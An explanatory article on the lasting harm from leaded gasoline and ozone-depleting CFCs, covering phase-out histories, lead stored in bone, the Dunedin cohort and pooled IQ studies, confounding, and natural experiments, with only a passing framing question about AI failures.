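# Permanent harm to people exposed to pollution that has since fallen, and what it implies for AI failures

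## What recovers when pollution stops?

Governments have almost entirely phased out leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), two sources of twentieth-century pollution. Lead from car exhaust harmed the developing brains of children who breathed or swallowed it. CFCs, the gases in older refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) radiation. As a result, more UV reached people's skin and eyes. The air in countries that banned leaded gasoline now contains a small fraction of the lead it once did, and the ozone layer is slowly thickening again, but many of the people who were exposed still live with the damage.

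Both optimists and pessimists about artificial intelligence (AI) cite past pollution as a mistake that humanity survived and then corrected. What does that description leave out? In particular, could an AI failure permanently harm the people it affects even if society recovers?

### Leaded gasoline

Oil companies began adding tetraethyllead, a liquid lead compound, to gasoline in the early 1920s to improve the performance of car engines. Its dangers were apparent by 1924, when dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery in the United States went to hospital after convulsions and five died. The additive stayed on sale, and by the 1970s almost all the gasoline produced in the world contained lead, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme.

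Removing lead from gasoline took about half a century. The United States began cutting back in the 1970s and banned leaded gasoline for cars in 1996. When UNEP started a campaign against the fuel in 2002, 117 countries still used it. Algeria was the last, and its service stations stopped selling it in July 2021.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Overview of Lead (Pb) Air Quality in the United States* (2025) puts national lead emissions at more than 200,000 tons in 1970, about 5,000 in 1990 and 611 in 2020. Aircraft, many of which still burn leaded fuel, account for 70 percent of the remaining emissions. The concentration of lead in the air also fell, by 99 percent between 1980 and 2018, according to EPA. The average American's blood held about 13 micrograms of lead per decilitre in the late 1970s and holds less than 1 today.

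### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are stable and barely toxic, but that stability also means almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They last long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. According to NOAA (2026), the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, ultraviolet radiation then splits the molecules and frees chlorine, or bromine from some related compounds. Over Antarctica, a ring of wind called the polar vortex holds extremely cold air in place. The freed atoms interact with cloud particles in this air, which leads to ozone loss. The result is the ozone hole, a region of very thin ozone that opens every southern spring.

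Scientists began to warn about CFCs in the 1970s, and concern grew after the ozone hole was discovered in the 1980s (Hosansky, 2021, *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*). On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to curb ozone-destroying chemicals. Later amendments added more substances and brought the deadlines forward. Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty.

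The ozone itself is further behind. If current policies hold, it should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from a 2022 international assessment and appear in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery may take longer, because factories still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products and some of these chemicals leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that leakage is typically 3.6 percent of production, while the reference scenario assumes 0.5 percent. If leakage continues at that rate, they project a delay of about seven years in the middle latitudes.

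The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA scientists attribute the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and say it would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

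### Three things called recovery

"The world has recovered from leaded gasoline" could mean three things: that the air is clean, that the lead is gone even from roadside soil and the skeletons of people who took it in, or that the people exposed think as clearly and live as long as they would have otherwise. Because "recovered" can describe all three, people easily take clean air as a sign that the stored lead is gone and the people exposed are well.

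Environmental recovery is the return of a pollutant, or of what it damaged (such as the ozone layer), towards its earlier level. Individual recovery is the return of an exposed person to the health or ability they would have had without the exposure. The amount of a pollutant stored in the body is distinct from both. Toxicologists call the total quantity of a substance in a person's body the body burden, and for lead most of it is in bone.

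Air, soil and health change at different speeds because different processes drive them. Airborne lead travels on particles that settle to the ground, the larger ones near the source and the smaller ones farther away, so the air clears quickly once cars stop emitting lead. But the lead remains where it lands, and UNEP lists dust, soil, drinking water and food crops among the things that leaded gasoline contaminated. Lead is an element, so it does not decay into something harmless. If lead disturbed the growth of a child's brain, removing the lead later does not let the brain repeat that growth.

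Ultraviolet radiation fits the scheme less neatly because it leaves no substance in the body. It does lasting damage to the DNA of skin cells, which can lead to cancer decades later. The pollutants that persist are the ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere. Over Antarctica, they have fallen since about 2000 by only about a third of the amount needed to return to their levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO.

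The definition of individual recovery depends on a comparison. A man who breaks his leg can compare the healed leg with the leg he had before. A child exposed to lead at age two had no adult abilities before the exposure, so the comparison has to be with the adult the child would otherwise have become, whom nobody can observe.

### A child born beside a busy road

A hypothetical girl is born in 1970 in a ground-floor flat on a busy road in an American city. The numbers given for her are invented but typical of that time and place.

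A doctor tests a three-year-old girl's blood and finds 20 micrograms of lead per decilitre (µg/dL), or tenth of a litre. She has roughly a litre of blood, so it contains about 200 micrograms of lead, which weighs as much as a few grains of table salt. That result would alarm a paediatrician today. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flags a child's blood lead at 3.5 µg/dL, a level it lowered from 5 in 2021. In the late 1970s, 88 percent of American children aged one to five had 10 µg/dL or more, according to the national survey that EPA uses to track the decline. The CDC level identifies children whose exposure is unusually high for their generation. It is not a safety threshold, and EPA holds that no level of exposure is safe.

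How long the lead stays depends on where in the body it is. The usual measure is the half-life, the time in which half of a stored amount is lost. After a time *t*, a store with half-life *T* still holds a fraction (1/2)^(*t*/*T*) of what it held at the start. Lead in blood has a half-life of roughly a month. If the girl's exposure ended overnight and nothing topped up her blood, 20 µg/dL would become 10 after one month, 5 after two, and less than 1 after five. Lead in dense bone has a half-life of decades. With a half-life of 20 years, a quarter of the lead in her bones in 1980 would still be there in 2020. (A growing child's skeleton rebuilds itself faster than an adult's, so the true figure for her would probably be lower.)

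In 2020 she is 50. The air on her old street is clean by historical standards, and a new test finds 1 µg/dL of lead in her blood. A blood lead level mainly reflects exposure in recent weeks and whatever lead her bones release, so her doctor could not tell from this low result alone whether she grew up on that street or on a remote farm. Some of the lead of the 1970s is still in her skeleton, and more of it lies in the soil outside the flat, where another family's children may play.

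Suppose also that lead lowered her IQ by five points, from 100 to 95. The average IQ score is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The loss moves her from the middle of the population to about the 37th percentile, but 95 is still a normal score, so she has no reason to suspect a loss. No test could detect it either, because a person's score can vary by a few points between sittings and nobody knows what she would have scored in cleaner air.

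### From one person to a cohort

For this reason, researchers look for these losses in groups. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, or enrolled together in a study and followed over time. If children with more lead in their blood score lower on average than otherwise similar children with less, the gap is an estimate of lead's effect, even though the loss can't be seen in any single child.

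Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben published the best-known national estimate of the harm from leaded gasoline in 2022. Duke University's *Lead Exposure in Last Century Shrank IQ Scores of Half of Americans* summarises it. They used records of children's blood lead, gasoline use and population to estimate the childhood lead exposure of every American alive in 2015, then converted that exposure into lost IQ points. They estimated a total loss of 824 million points, an average of nearly three per person and up to six for people born in the mid-to-late 1960s. They calculated this loss rather than measuring it in each person, so the estimate can be no more accurate than the IQ loss they assumed per microgram of lead.

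Losing a few IQ points may often matter little to one person, but across a population such losses matter most at the extremes. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people fall below 70, a score that psychologists use as one sign of intellectual disability. A loss of three points for everyone would raise that share to 3.6 percent, and a loss of six would more than double it, to 5.5 percent. A six-point loss moves only people who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 76 below the line, so Duke University's description of the losses as large enough to push people with scores below 85 under 70 is true only of some of them.

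IQ points have two further limits as a measure of harm. First, they measure performance on certain mental tasks and leave out much else that researchers connect with lead, such as mental illness and heart disease. Second, they are relative, because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100 using a new sample of people. A generation in which everyone had lost five points could still average 100 on a test calibrated to that generation. An estimate that lead lowered a cohort's IQ by five points therefore compares the cohort with how it would have scored without lead, which itself has to be estimated.

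National averages mix cohorts, so average blood lead or average ability can improve as exposed people die and unexposed people are born, even though the woman from the busy road stays the same.

For illnesses, the corresponding measure is excess incidence, the number of new cases beyond those expected without the exposure. Suppose that 10,000 people would ordinarily develop 2,000 skin cancers over their lives, but develop 2,100 after ozone loss, an excess of 100. A doctor cannot tell which 100 of the 2,100 patients would have escaped cancer under an undamaged ozone layer. The excess also depends on the comparison used. In the simulation that Hosansky reports, the Montreal Protocol prevented more than 99 percent of the potential harm to Americans' health from ozone destruction, compared with a world without the treaty. There are still more skin cancers and cataracts in that simulation than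 if the ozone layer had never thinned, and people born between about 1950 and 2000 fare worst.

The woman born in 1970 also belongs to that group. Her extra exposure to ultraviolet radiation began in childhood. Skin cancer mostly occurs later in life, so the excess cases in the simulation peak decades after the ozone loss began. Ultraviolet levels return to those of 1980 by the mid-2040s, when she will be about 75.

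## Do children exposed to lead ever catch up?

Children exposed to lead do not seem to catch up, even though their brains go on developing for many years after the exposure ends. The paediatric review *Lead Toxicity in Children* (2020) calls the consequences permanent, and the longest follow-ups broadly support that. New Zealanders who had more lead in their blood at age 11 scored lower on cognitive tests than their peers at 38 and again at 45, and the gap had grown since primary school.

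It is harder to show that lead caused the gap. Researchers can't deliberately give children lead, so most compare children who happened to take in more with children who took in less, and the two groups may differ in other ways too.

### How lead disturbs a developing brain

When an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium flows in and triggers the release of a chemical messenger, which crosses a narrow gap, the synapse, to the next cell. Lead mimics calcium and can enter cells through calcium channels (Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger, 2024, *Lead Poisoning*). Inside, it binds to some of the proteins that calcium would otherwise switch on. In experiments on animals and isolated cells, lead makes the sending cell release less messenger when a pulse arrives and more when there is no pulse.

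Lead also blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell that is important for learning. The receptor opens fully only if the messenger arrives while the receiving cell is already active. It then lets in calcium, which starts the changes that strengthen the synapse. When lead blocks the receptor, connections between cells that are active together strengthen less.

This matters most in childhood because a young brain forms far more synapses than it will keep. Over the following years it removes many of them, a process called pruning, and activity helps determine which ones survive. Lead present during those years can therefore change the adult brain's wiring. If the lead later leaves the brain, signals may pass more normally, but the surplus synapses do not grow back to be pruned again.

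Small children also take in more lead. They put their hands in their mouths, and they absorb lead more readily than adults do.

Researchers have not settled at which age lead exposure is most dangerous. In the largest pooled analysis of childhood cohorts, lead in umbilical-cord blood no longer predicted IQ once the researchers accounted for lead at school age, although many had expected exposure before birth to matter most. However, *Heavy metal exposure in early life*, a thesis that uses Uganda's phase-out of leaded gasoline, finds larger losses in mathematics and English among children exposed at younger ages. The effects of exposure at different ages are difficult to separate because a child with high blood lead at two usually still has high blood lead at six.

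### The Dunedin Study

The Dunedin Study follows 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973. In the 1970s and 1980s, the air in New Zealand's cities regularly contained more lead than international standards allowed, largely because of cars. Researchers measured the lead in the blood of 579 of the children at age 11. Among those they later followed up, levels averaged 11 µg/dL and ranged from 4 to 31. These levels were normal for a city in a rich country at the time.

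*Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status* (Reuben, Caspi and colleagues, 2017) compared the blood results with IQ and occupation at age 38. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With MRI Measurements of Structural Brain Integrity* (Reuben, Elliott and colleagues, 2020) added brain scans and another IQ test at age 45. The table gives the average difference associated with each extra 5 µg/dL of blood lead at age 11. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data.

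| Outcome | Age | People | Difference per extra 5 µg/dL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 38 | 533 | 1.61 points lower | 0.74 to 2.48 lower |
| Occupational status (scale of 10 to 90) | 38 | 541 | 1.79 units lower | 0.40 to 3.17 lower |
| IQ | 45 | 528 | 2.07 points lower | 0.74 to 3.39 lower |
| Surface area of the cortex | 45 | 508 | 1.19 cm² smaller | 0.02 to 2.35 smaller |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 45 | 508 | 0.10 cm³ smaller | 0.03 to 0.17 smaller |
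| Brain age estimated from the scan | 45 | 512 | 0.77 years older | 0.02 to 1.51 older |
| Memory and attention problems, according to others | 45 | 511 | 0.12 standard deviations more | 0.01 to 0.23 more |
| Memory and attention problems, according to the participant | 45 | 524 | 0.02 standard deviations fewer | 0.10 fewer to 0.07 more |

All these figures are adjusted for sex, the mother's IQ and the family's social position. Those for age 38 are also adjusted for the participant's own childhood IQ.

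At age 38, the deficits were clearest in perceptual reasoning, such as solving visual puzzles, and in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Verbal comprehension and processing speed showed no statistically significant difference. Participants with higher lead levels had also fallen further in occupational status relative to their parents, and the decline in IQ accounted for an estimated 40 percent of this association.

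The last two rows of the table describe the same people. Each participant named someone who knew them well, and the researchers asked both people about the participant's memory and attention over the past year. Participants with more childhood lead did not report more problems, but their friends and relatives did, without knowing anyone's lead level. This fits the invented woman from the busy road, who had no reason to suspect a loss. The difference that friends and relatives reported was small, though, and its interval comes close to zero.

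The scans suggest that the loss has a physical counterpart. Each extra 5 µg/dL was associated with a cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) about 0.6 percent smaller in area, a hippocampus (a structure essential for memory) about 1 percent smaller in volume, and a slightly lower score on a measure of white matter, the wiring between brain regions. Adjusting for these brain differences shrank the association between lead and IQ by about a quarter, which suggests that the IQ loss and the brain differences tended to occur in the same people.

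Lead showed no clear link with the thickness of the cortex or with the small bright patches that indicate damage to white matter. Reuben and colleagues suggest this is because cortical thickness peaks by about age two, whereas the cortex's area, the hippocampus and the white matter keep growing through childhood, when these children were still breathing lead. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also tested six main brain measures without correcting for the number of tests. Under a strict correction, only the hippocampus result would remain significant.

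Reuben, Knodt and colleagues (2024) looked at that result more closely in *Childhood blood-lead level predicts lower general, non-selective hippocampal subfield volumes in midlife*. They divided the hippocampus into 24 parts, 12 on each side, and all 24 were smaller in people with more childhood lead. Fourteen of the differences remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, and nine after also adjusting for social position and the mother's IQ. They used the same 508 scans, so their paper shows how widespread the difference is within the hippocampus but does not independently confirm it. Some support comes from the Cincinnati Lead Study in the United States, where researchers had already found that, among 157 young adults, those with higher childhood lead had smaller volumes in several regions of the cortex.

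No childhood scans exist, so a single scan at 45 cannot show whether a small hippocampus never grew to full size or has shrunk since.

### Exposure across social classes

In the United States, lead exposure is concentrated among the poor. Poverty can also lower test scores in other ways, for example through worse schools, so it could make lead look more harmful than it is. Epidemiologists call something that affects both the exposure and the outcome a confounder. They can adjust for a confounder, roughly by comparing children who are alike in that respect, but only as well as they can measure it. Household income, for instance, is a poor guide to how often a parent reads to a child.

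This problem hardly arose in Dunedin, where children's blood lead was almost unrelated to their family's social position. The correlation was −0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Children of professionals and labourers breathed much the same air. The correlation with the mother's IQ was also small, at −0.06. Adjusting for both reduced the IQ difference at age 45 only slightly, from 2.34 to 2.07 points for each 5 µg/dL of blood lead. If social class or the mother's intelligence had produced most of the association, the adjustment should have reduced it much more.

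The childhood tests help answer another objection, that lower ability causes higher lead exposure, perhaps because some children keep putting dirty objects in their mouths until a later age. The Dunedin children took IQ tests at seven and nine, and those scores barely correlated (−0.03) with their lead level at 11, when it was first measured.

A confounder that varied independently of social class, such as another pollutant in traffic fumes, could still account for part of the difference. The sample was also 93 percent white and came from one city. Almost all the children had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL, so the study provides little evidence about the much lower levels common today.

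### A fixed deficit or a widening one?

In Dunedin, children exposed to lead fell further behind over time instead of catching up. If lead had done all its damage early and the damage had then stayed the same, they would have remained a constant distance behind.

Participants with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood at age 11 lost an average of 1.68 IQ points between childhood and age 38, while the rest gained an average of 1.22. The difference between these changes was 2.90 points (interval 1.20 to 4.61) by age 38 and 3.67 points (interval 2.03 to 5.31) by age 45.

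IQ is relative, so a fall in IQ between nine and 45 means that a person fell behind the rest of the cohort. An exposed child whose IQ fell may still have become better at solving problems, but more slowly than the others.

The change between ages 38 and 45 is weak evidence that the gap is still widening, because the two intervals overlap so much. The evidence that it widened between childhood and 38 is stronger. But if lead harms the brain in the first years of life, we would expect the children with more lead to have already scored lower at seven and nine, and they did not. Other cohorts, including those in the pooled analysis, did show a deficit around the start of school.

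The timing of the blood test may partly explain why the gap widened. The test came two years after the second childhood IQ test, and since the half-life of lead in blood is about a month, it may be a poor measure of how much lead a child had at two or three. Or the damage may have become visible only when school and work demanded more of the affected abilities. Exposure also continued after the test. New Zealand began to phase out leaded gasoline in the late 1980s, when the participants were in their mid-teens, and finished in 1996, when they were about 23. Nobody measured their lead levels as adults or the lead in their bones. The gap could therefore have widened because a childhood injury slowly got worse, because later exposure did further harm, or both.

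Relying on one blood test could also bias the size of the estimate in either direction. Random error in measuring an exposure usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. But lead levels tend to peak in toddlers. If a child with 5 µg/dL more than a classmate at 11 had 10 µg/dL more at age two, the study would overstate the harm per microgram by attributing the effect of the 10 µg/dL difference to the 5 µg/dL one. The Dunedin study is better evidence that the more exposed children did worse for decades than for any particular loss per microgram.

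Teeth reflect lead exposure over a longer period than blood does. In an early American study that Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger describe, Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the dentine of children who had no symptoms of poisoning. Ten years later, the group with more lead was 7.4 times as likely to have dropped out of school and 5.8 times as likely to have a reading disability as the group with less. These ratios are much more dramatic than two IQ points, but the study lacked Dunedin's advantage of equal exposure across social classes.

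Few other cohorts with early blood tests have reached middle age. *Low-level environmental lead exposure in childhood and adult intellectual function* (Mazumdar, Bellinger and colleagues, 2011) followed a Boston cohort into adulthood but could test only 43 participants, too few to separate the effects of lead from other influences.

A loss of two IQ points is small for one person, and Reuben and colleagues say effects of this size would not lead a doctor to offer treatment. Blood lead at 11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in IQ at 38. The effect on occupational status is also small, at 1.79 units on a scale that puts an office cashier at 28 and a personal assistant at 44. For most participants, lead mattered much less than family and schooling. Each of them could still have suffered a lasting loss, and the total could be large when nearly everyone in a generation has been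 exposed.

### The loss at lower levels

Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, combined the records of 1,333 children from seven cohorts in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Researchers had followed the children from birth or infancy and tested most of their IQs between about five and seven. The analysis allowed for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of the home environment, which visitors had scored for how much stimulation it offered. The curve that the authors fitted was

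IQ = *a* − 2.70 × ln(blood lead),

where *a* depends on the child's other circumstances and ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, every doubling of blood lead costs the same 1.9 IQ points, whether it is from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 10 to 20. The loss per microgram is therefore much greater at the bottom of the range:

| Increase in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated IQ loss | 95% interval | Loss per µg/dL |
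|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 points | 2.4 to 5.3 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 points | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 points | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.11 |

The curve also provides a rough check on the Dunedin estimate. It gives a loss of about 1.2 points for a difference of 5 µg/dL centred on the Dunedin average. The Dunedin estimate at age 45 is a loss of 2.07 points, and its interval easily includes 1.2.

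The curve compares different children at one time, so it does not show that a child whose blood lead falls from 20 to 10 µg/dL will gain 1.9 points. It takes treatment trials to find out whether lowering a child's lead restores any ability.

An *Erratum* (2019) corrected errors in the analysis. For the Boston children, the authors had used scores from only one part of the IQ test. They had also added 1 instead of subtracting it when converting some of the Boston blood results, which made those results 2 µg/dL too high. The correction changed the estimates slightly. According to the authors, EPA and other investigators concluded that the errors did not alter the findings about low levels of lead.

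The seven cohorts had measured lead at several ages, and Lanphear and colleagues based their main results on the measurement closest to the IQ test because it predicted IQ best. Claire Ernhart, who had run one of the cohorts, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that this measurement might predict IQ best because it also reflected social differences that the analysis had not fully removed. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the collaborators, originally including Ernhart, had agreed in advance how to choose the measurement so that nobody could pick a favourable result afterwards. That answers a charge of cherry-picking well, but it doesn't rule out leftover confounding. After the correction, lead in early childhood fitted the IQ scores about as well as lead at school age, so the data do not show that later exposure matters more.

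The evidence for the steep slope at low levels is weaker than the smooth curve suggests. Only 103 of the children had never had a blood lead level of 7.5 µg/dL or more. Among them, each additional microgram per deciliter was associated with a score 2.94 points lower, compared with 0.16 points among the others. At that rate, a child with 6 µg/dL would score almost 15 points below an otherwise identical child with 1 µg/dL, which is hard to believe. The confidence interval for the 103 children runs from 0.71 to 5.16 points per microgram, so the true slope could be much gentler. When the researchers moved the dividing line to 10 µg/dL, the slope was still steeper below it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

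There might be a biological reason for a steeper slope at low levels, for example if the first lead to reach the brain binds to the most sensitive proteins, leaving fewer for further lead to bind to. More recent data support harm at low levels even if the slope is no steeper there. *Early-life low lead levels = poor academic achievement in childhood and adolescence* (Education Research Report, 2025) describes a cohort study in which each extra unit of lead was associated with about the same loss in school results below and above the level at which health authorities recommend further action. The association persisted throughout the school grades, with no sign that the children were catching up.

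### Could family background explain the results?

The pooled cohorts, unlike Dunedin, included many places where poorer children had more lead. Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof, who work for the consultancy Ramboll, reanalysed the same seven cohorts in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ* (2020). They identified the mother's IQ, education and marital status and the home environment as very likely confounders. They concluded that below 5 µg/dL these factors could outweigh or obscure the effect of lead, but warned that the data were too limited for reliable predictions at such low levels.

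Social factors and parental IQ account for more than half of the variation in children's cognitive performance, and lead for only 1 or 2 percent. This is a good reason to measure family background carefully, because a small error in measuring it could look like a small effect of lead. But it isn't evidence that lead has no effect. Similarly, a serious illness can stunt a child's growth even though genes explain far more of the variation in people's height than childhood illness does.

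Their statistical method is also open to question. They argue that researchers who adjust for a confounder must also include its interaction with lead, which tests whether lead does more harm in some families than in others. That test is useful, but adjustment can remove confounding without it if researchers have measured the confounder well and described its effect correctly. Their more persuasive point is that no cohort measured family background perfectly.

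*Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Levy and colleagues, 2005) cites a warning from a study of confounding against attributing differences of 3 to 10 IQ points to an environmental exposure. Most estimates of lead's effect on IQ are in that range or below it. The warning applies most to a single study in which poorer children were exposed to more lead, and less to the Dunedin study.

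Publication bias is a separate concern, because studies that find harm may be easier to publish than studies that find none. In *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning in the Developing World?*, Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues combined observational studies of lead and learning and adjusted for both this bias and measured confounders. They estimated a loss of 0.12 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of blood lead. On an IQ scale that would be 1.8 points, compared with 2.7 in the pooled analysis. The comparison is loose because they studied several kinds of learning, but it suggests that the pooled estimate may be about 50% too high, not that the effect is zero.

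### Natural experiments

Some changes in lead exposure have little to do with a family's choices or income. Sweden reduced the lead in its gasoline from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and children's exposure fell much more in some places than in others. Economists could therefore compare changes over time across these places instead of comparing families directly.

Suppose average test scores rise by three points from one generation to the next in a town where lead fell sharply, and by one point in a town where it hardly fell. The estimated benefit of less lead is the difference, two points. The estimate depends only on how much each town's scores changed, so it doesn't matter if the first town has always been poorer, or if a national school reform helped both towns equally. The method fails if something else, such as the quality of schools, also improved in the first town but not the second.

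Nilsson (2009), in *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure*, applied this idea to all Swedish children in nine birth cohorts. Those with less early exposure did better at school, had higher cognitive ability and did better in the labour market as young adults. Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2017), in *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood*, followed 800,000 children from birth into adulthood, combining a new measure of lead exposure with official records of school results, graduation, crime, earnings, and cognitive and non-cognitive skills. Those with less early exposure again had better outcomes as adults.

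The Swedish studies address confounding better than adjusting for family background could. They also suggest that exposed children had not fully caught up by the end of school, because differences remained in their adult outcomes.

In *Do Low Levels of Blood Lead Reduce Children's Future Test Scores?*, Aizer, Currie and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of lower lead levels on children in Rhode Island. They linked the preschool blood tests of children born in the state between 1997 and 2005 to their school tests in third grade, at about age eight. American children with high blood lead are also more likely to be poor, to live with one parent and to have a less educated mother, according to NBER's *The Effect of Low Levels of Blood Lead on Children's Test Scores*, so the researchers used two statistical strategies to isolate the effect of lead.

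They found that 1 µg/dL less lead lowered the chance of being far below the expected standard by 0.96 percentage points in reading and 0.79 in mathematics. In reading, 12 percent of the children were that far behind, so with 1 µg/dL less lead, about 110 in every 1,000 would be far behind instead of 120.

### Lead and the ageing brain

At 45, the Dunedin participants were too young to show whether childhood lead exposure causes dementia. Reuben and colleagues raise the possibility as a hypothesis for further study, because small brain volumes and a decline in ability by middle age can both precede dementia.

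Even a deficit that never grows could have larger consequences in old age. If two people's scores fall at the same rate of half a point a year after 65, but one starts three points lower because of lead, that person reaches any given level of impairment six years earlier. If lead also speeds up the decline, the gap will be longer than six years.

Studies of older adults provide some evidence of faster cognitive decline. Lanphear's 2024 review reports that, in a study that followed people over time, those with more lead in their blood or bones lost cognitive ability more quickly, particularly if they carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The review found inconclusive evidence on whether lead exposure early in life raises the risk of Alzheimer's itself.

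Unlike studies of people, animal experiments can control the timing of exposure. In one experiment that Reuben, Knodt and colleagues describe, rats exposed to lead early in life first showed damage in particular parts of the hippocampus, then more general damage as they aged. This shows that damage from early exposure can spread later, at least in rats.

The effects of early and late exposure are difficult to separate in people. Someone who breathed a lot of lead as a child still carries some of it in their bones in old age, and changes in bone, such as those after menopause, release it into the blood. Faster cognitive decline at 75 could therefore come from damage done at five or from lead that reached the brain at 70.

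## Where is the lead that left the air?

Most of the lead that left the air is now in soil, and a much smaller amount is in people's bones. Bones still release some of their lead into the blood, especially during pregnancy and in later life, and wind and traffic stir contaminated dust back into the air.

### How lead gets into bone

Lead accumulates in bone because it resembles calcium, which is also why it can enter nerve cells. Bone mineral consists largely of calcium and phosphate, and lead can take calcium's place as the mineral forms. When the body later dissolves that mineral, it releases the lead along with the calcium, as Popovic, McNeill and colleagues (2005) explain in *Impact of Occupational Exposure on Lead Levels in Women*.

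Most of the lead that enters the body soon leaves it. *Association between Bone Turnover, Micronutrient Intake, and Blood Lead Levels* (Jackson, Cromer and Panneerselvamm, 2010) reports that about 92 percent passes out in urine and faeces, and that about 90 percent of the rest, or about 7 percent of the total, goes into bones and teeth. But lead stays there much longer than in other tissues, so bones and teeth contain about 94 percent of the lead in an adult's body and about 73 percent in a child's, according to CDC's *What is the Biological Fate of Lead in the Body?*.

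Compact bone forms the hard shafts of limb bones, such as the shinbone, while spongy bone, a porous mesh, fills the vertebrae and the kneecap. Lead collects wherever bone is hardening fastest at the time of exposure, which is mostly spongy bone in children and both types in adults. The body constantly dissolves old bone and replaces it, and this happens faster in spongy bone.

### How long lead stays there

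The review *Toxicokinetics of bone lead* (1991) puts the turnover of compact bone at about 2 percent a year and that of the spine at about 8 percent. If lead leaves at the same rate as the bone around it, and no new lead arrives, the fraction left after *t* years is

*e*^(−*kt*),

where *k* is the yearly rate, 0.02 or 0.08.

| Years since exposure ended | Lead left in compact bone | Lead left in the spine |
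|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 45% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 30 | 55% | 9% |
| 50 | 37% | 2% |

These rates correspond to half-lives of about 35 years in compact bone and nine years in the spine. The real decline is probably slower, because some of the lead that leaves one piece of bone travels through the blood and settles in another.

Researchers can check such figures in living people by aiming weak radiation at a bone and measuring the X-rays its lead atoms give off. *Low-Level Lead Exposure, Metabolic Syndrome, and Heart Rate Variability* reports that in a group of American men, lead in the kneecap fell by 23 percent over three years, while lead in the shin did not change. The kneecap result implies a half-life of about eight years. At 2 percent a year, lead in the shin would have fallen by only 6 percent in three years, a change that could easily have gone undetected.

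Published half-lives for lead range from weeks to decades, partly because researchers have measured different things. CDC gives 28 to 36 days for lead in adult blood, while *Toxicokinetics of bone lead* gives 5 to 19 years for the decline in blood lead among former lead workers. Both can be right. A worker might have 40 µg/dL of lead in his blood, 30 from his current job and 10 from his bones. Five months after he leaves the job, the 30 has fallen to about 1, but his bones still supply nearly 10. From then on, his blood lead falls only as fast as his bone lead does. Children show a similar delay. Those whom health departments were following because they had 10 µg/dL or more took slightly over a year on average to drop below 10.

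Estimates of lead's half-life in bone also vary. Jackson and colleagues give 12 to 27 years, and ATSDR's *Toxicokinetics, Susceptible Populations, Biomarkers, Chemical Interactions*, a draft from the US agency that assesses toxic substances, gives one to two decades. The result depends on age, health, which bone is measured and the time since exposure. Suppose a skeleton starts with equal amounts of lead in compact and spongy bone, which lose it at 2 and 8 percent a year. At first the whole skeleton loses 5 percent a year, a half-life of about 14 years. Thirty years later, most of the remaining lead is in compact bone, and the half-life has lengthened to about 24 years. A single figure for the whole skeleton, such as 20 years, is therefore only a rough average.

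### Telling old lead from new

A blood test alone can't separate old lead from new, but measuring the lead's isotopes sometimes can. Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in mass. Lead has four stable ones, and three of them build up in rock as uranium and thorium decay, so their proportions differ between ore deposits. Smelting the ore, burning the lead in an engine or breathing it in barely changes those proportions.

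Gulson, Taylor and Eisman (2016), in *Bone remodeling during pregnancy and post-partum assessed by metal lead levels*, describe how researchers used isotopes to study women who had migrated to Australia, mostly from Europe. Much of the lead in the Australian environment comes from ore about 1.7 billion years old, and its isotope ratios are unlike those of European lead. A woman who grew up in Europe has European lead in her bones. After she moves, the lead she takes in from air, dust and food is Australian. The share of her blood lead that comes from her old home is roughly

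(*B* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*),

where *B* is the isotope ratio in her blood, *N* the ratio in her new surroundings and *O* the ratio in her old ones. If the old ratio were 18.0, the new one 16.5 and the ratio in her blood 17.4 (all invented), the share would be 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent.

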